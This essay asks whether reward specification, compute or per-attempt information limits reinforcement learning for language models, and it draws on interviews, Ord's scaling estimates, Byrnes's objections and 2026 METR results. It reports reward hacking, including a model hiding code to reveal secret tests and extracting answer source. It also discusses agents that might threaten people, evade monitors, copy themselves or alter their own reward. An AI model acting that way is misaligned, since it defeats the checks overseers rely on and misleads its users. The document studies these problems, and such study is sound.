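Vamplew and colleagues describe how separate objectives could also help a system detect an unfamiliar trade-off, using the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory. A system that tracks animal safety, human safety and production separately could detect that it has never had to trade animal safety against the other two, and then ask a person or shut down safely. A system with a single reward would pick the action with the highest expected return, even if nobody had considered that trade-off. But the designers would have had to include animal safety as an objective, which is easy to overlook in a factory.

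## Is reward specification what limits reinforcement learning now?

A bottleneck is the input whose improvement would bring the most progress for the same money or effort. It need not be the input that costs the most. A company with twenty delivery robots and one charging point has spent nearly all its money on robots, but a second charging point would probably increase deliveries more than a twenty-first robot. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with sound rewards, computing power to train on them, and attempts the model can learn from. Researchers have called each of these the bottleneck.

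### The market for training tasks

Reward specification for language models has become an industry. Developers buy or build training environments, such as a copy of a shopping website or a code repository, and tasks for them. Each task has a prompt and a grader that scores the model's attempt. In January 2026, Barber and Denain published, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, what they had learned from 18 people at companies that make or use these environments and tasks.

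The interviewees consistently said that the most important requirement for a task is that it resist reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution online, or find it in a later version of the code that the task's builder forgot to remove. One founder said that closing such gaps takes "many many iterations". Reward hacking was still the top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

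The main operational problem was making more tasks without making worse ones. Experts are fairly easy to find, according to another founder, but hard to manage and check. Some contractors may simply have a language model do the work. Prices vary widely:

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
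| Computing used to train on one task | $2,400 |

The last figure is an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments. If it is right, training on a task usually costs more than buying it, so buying cheaper tasks can cost more overall. Suppose tasks cost $500 each, plus $2,400 for computing, and 30% of them are useless because the grader is faulty or the task is impossible. Each useful task then costs $2,900/0.7, or about $4,140. If tasks cost $1,000 and only 10% are useless, each useful one costs about $3,780. The saving would be larger if some of the bad tasks also taught the model to cheat.

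Spending on environments is large but much smaller than spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with the about $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Investment has continued. For example, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 to build environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

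The small share of spending could mean that rewards are easy to supply, or that money can't buy good tasks quickly enough, as the interviewees describe. However, many interviewees sell environments and have an interest in calling them scarce. Much of their work, such as building a convincing copy of Slack or finding tasks of the right difficulty, also has little to do with rewards. The interviews are good evidence that good tasks are scarce, but they don't show how much of the scarcity comes from graders.

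### Ord's exchange rate

The argument that compute is the tighter limit comes mainly from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. A developer can use more compute for reinforcement learning during training, or for inference (running the finished model), for instance by letting it reason for longer. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute is needed to match the improvement from more inference compute.

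He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME problems as computing increases about a hundredfold. The score rises from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference, and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. Both charts plot computing on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, and the points on each lie close to a straight line. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases.

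If $s$ is the number of points gained per tenfold increase, matching an increase in inference by a factor $m$ requires increasing reinforcement learning by

$$m^{\,s_{\text{inference}}/s_{\text{RL}}} \approx m^2$$

A threefold increase in inference compute therefore improves scores about as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and a hundredfold increase improves them about as much as a 10,000-fold increase. The 10,000 is rounded, and the exact scores from the o1 charts give about 4,300.

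Ord checks the rule against later models. A chart for o1 and its successor o3 shows scores rising from 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold, which fits the rule well. With ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 also reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was similar, but this supports the rule only if training increased another tenfold for GPT-5, which Ord infers.

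Such poor returns were affordable because reinforcement learning at first cost very little compared with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training, which makes training 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that the two stages cost about the same for its model Grok 4, released in July 2025. That November, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before cheap scaling ended. By his rule, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

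Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with parts of this argument but finds the evidence thin. The slopes come from a few points on charts, mostly for a single kind of maths problem. Better algorithms can also make the slope steeper. In one study at much smaller scales, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI's slope doubled, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning would improve performance as much as a hundredfold increase in inference, and the penalty would disappear.

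The exchange rate also applies only to tasks a model can already solve by reasoning for longer. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not have done with any amount of inference. These tasks are often expensive at first, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $500 in two years.

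Epoch AI also replies that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o3, largely through better and more varied tasks and environments. This point matters more for reward specification. Ord takes the tasks as given in his curves, but if good tasks make the curve steeper, some of what looks like a shortage of computing is really a shortage of good tasks.

### How little each attempt teaches

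In an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord suggests why the returns might be so poor. During pre-training, a model learns up to 16 bits from each token at the start and perhaps 3 by the end. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, it learns at most one bit from a whole attempt. A hard maths problem might take 10,000 tokens to attempt, and a long software task might take a million.

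Even one bit is a maximum. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the result of an attempt carries

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. That is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time but only 0.14 when it succeeds 2% of the time.

Exploration is a related limit, since a model learns nothing from a task it never solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of solving a task at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 6% for a model with a 0.1% success rate.

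Ord warns against reading too much into these figures, because learning whether a plan worked may be far more useful than learning the exact wording of an internet comment. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit per attempt. But it requires specifying more of the reward, and a model may learn to exploit it, as the campus robot could by circling a checkpoint forever.

Ord guesses that sparse information makes reinforcement learning narrow, so that models would become very good at what developers train them on and improve less elsewhere. If so, each new field would need its own tasks and graders, which is the labour problem Mathewson described. The small models that got better at maths after training on chat are some evidence against his guess, though they may only have been using what they learned in pre-training.

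### Rewards from the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton think the limit can be lifted. In their essay *The Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that an agent whose reward comes from people's opinions of its plans can't discover strategies those people don't appreciate. They would rather base the reward on the results of the agent's actions. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor's might depend on exam results. The user would state a broad goal, a neural network would turn suitable measurements into a reward, and the user's feedback would adjust the network over time.

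This would save a great deal of labour, because most of the reward would come from measurements of the world and a little human feedback would guide a lot of learning. But each measurement is still a proxy. The health assistant could raise the step count by persuading the user to walk on an injured ankle. Silver and Sutton rely on feedback to catch such problems, and suggest that people could correct a bad reward before it does serious damage.

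The safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that this doesn't explain how to make an agent want what its user wants. In *Reward Function Design*, which collects several of his arguments, he describes two ways it could fail. One is reward hacking. For example, an agent that needs positive feedback could get it by threatening people. If the reward depends only on behaviour people can see, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for being caught lying. The agent may then learn to avoid being caught, much as the hospital robot learned to take the short cut where the monitor rarely looked.

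The other failure can happen even if the reward is correct. Advanced agents would choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, and this estimate can be wrong in new situations. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their brains would reward them for taking it. The reward can correct the estimate after the agent carries out a plan, but that is too late if the plan was to copy itself onto the internet or change its own reward function. This is a serious problem for a scheme that relies on fixing the reward along the way.

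One response is that companies will have to solve much of this anyway. A model that invents research results is useless for research, so developers will notice, penalise the behaviour and train again. The low cheating rates of OpenAI's latest models suggest this can work for faults that people notice. The argument is weaker for the faults that worry Byrnes most, because deception that nobody discovers doesn't reduce sales.

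People could also hold back the reward until they are sure of the result, for instance by rewarding a business plan only once the business has made money. This makes the reward harder to game, but rewards then come later and less often, and people still have to make the judgements. Ord quotes Steve Newman's remark that "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress". A more faithful reward can therefore give a model even less information to learn from, unless someone finds algorithms that learn much more from each result.

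Byrnes proposes studying rewards that depend partly on what is happening inside the agent's network, which is how he believes human social instincts work. He has no finished design. His argument is about future agents that work somewhat like the human brain. It applies to language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning, so results from current models are only indirect evidence for or against it.

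### What happened in 2026

If computing for reinforcement learning were about to hold back progress, there should be signs of a slowdown. The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing.

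The slowdown hasn't arrived. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is still a tenfold increase each year ($2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$). In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% under different treatments of the uncertainty in human completion times, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

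This suggests that if the returns to extra reinforcement learning have fallen, something else has made up for the decline. It doesn't refute Ord, who estimated the returns to only one input, because horizons also grow with better pre-training, longer reasoning and better tasks.

METR also assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The evidence is hard to judge from outside because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Even when progress is accelerating, one input may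 still limit it more than the others.

Uneven progress across fields is better evidence about rewards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. This pattern is expected if reinforcement learning works best where a verifier can supply the reward. But developers also chose to concentrate on programming and mathematics, so their extra effort may explain part of the difference.

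METR's November report included some tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, though the models' work had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

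These results count against the idea that models stop improving on tasks that can't be checked automatically. They don't show what caused the improvement, which could be rubrics and model judges, skills carried over from checkable tasks, or better pre-training. There are also too few tasks to say how fast models are improving on them, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

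The evaluation-design task is especially relevant to reward specification because designing an evaluation, much like designing a training task, requires deciding what counts as success and writing a grader that a model can't fool. If models could do this well, the shortage of good tasks might ease quickly. In June, METR (2026) noticed a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5, which made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

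The gap is larger in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares companies' internal data with extrapolations from METR's chart, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports that the actual length was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

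Rewards do not explain all of this gap. Real work comes with vague instructions and background known only to colleagues, and a model could fail for lack of that background even if its training rewards had been perfect. But a shortage of computing alone does not easily explain the gap either, since the same models do so well on long tasks with clear answers.

### Ability and intended behaviour

A model that can do a task may not do it in the way its users intended. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. It cheated so often that its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

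Finding hidden tests takes considerable skill, so the problem was hardly a lack of ability. More computing power would not have fixed it either. Further reinforcement learning increased such behaviour in the four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared.

Suppose a developer could have either unlimited computing or perfect graders. With unlimited computing and today's graders, models would probably improve a great deal at mathematics and programming, where checks are good and training can tolerate some random errors in them. On work that only a flawed judge can score, more training would push models further towards answers the judge wrongly rewards. If the developer instead had perfect graders and today's computing, models might improve relatively little at mathematics, but they could be trained directly on legal advice, research planning and patient care.

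Compute and the information in each attempt probably limit ability on checkable tasks more than reward specification does. On other tasks, reward specification probably matters more, though the evidence from 2026 is indirect. The case that reward specification is the main limit is strongest for getting models to behave as intended. However, Byrnes's second objection still applies: perfect graders would remove reward hacking, but they would not guarantee that a model behaves as intended in situations its training never covered.
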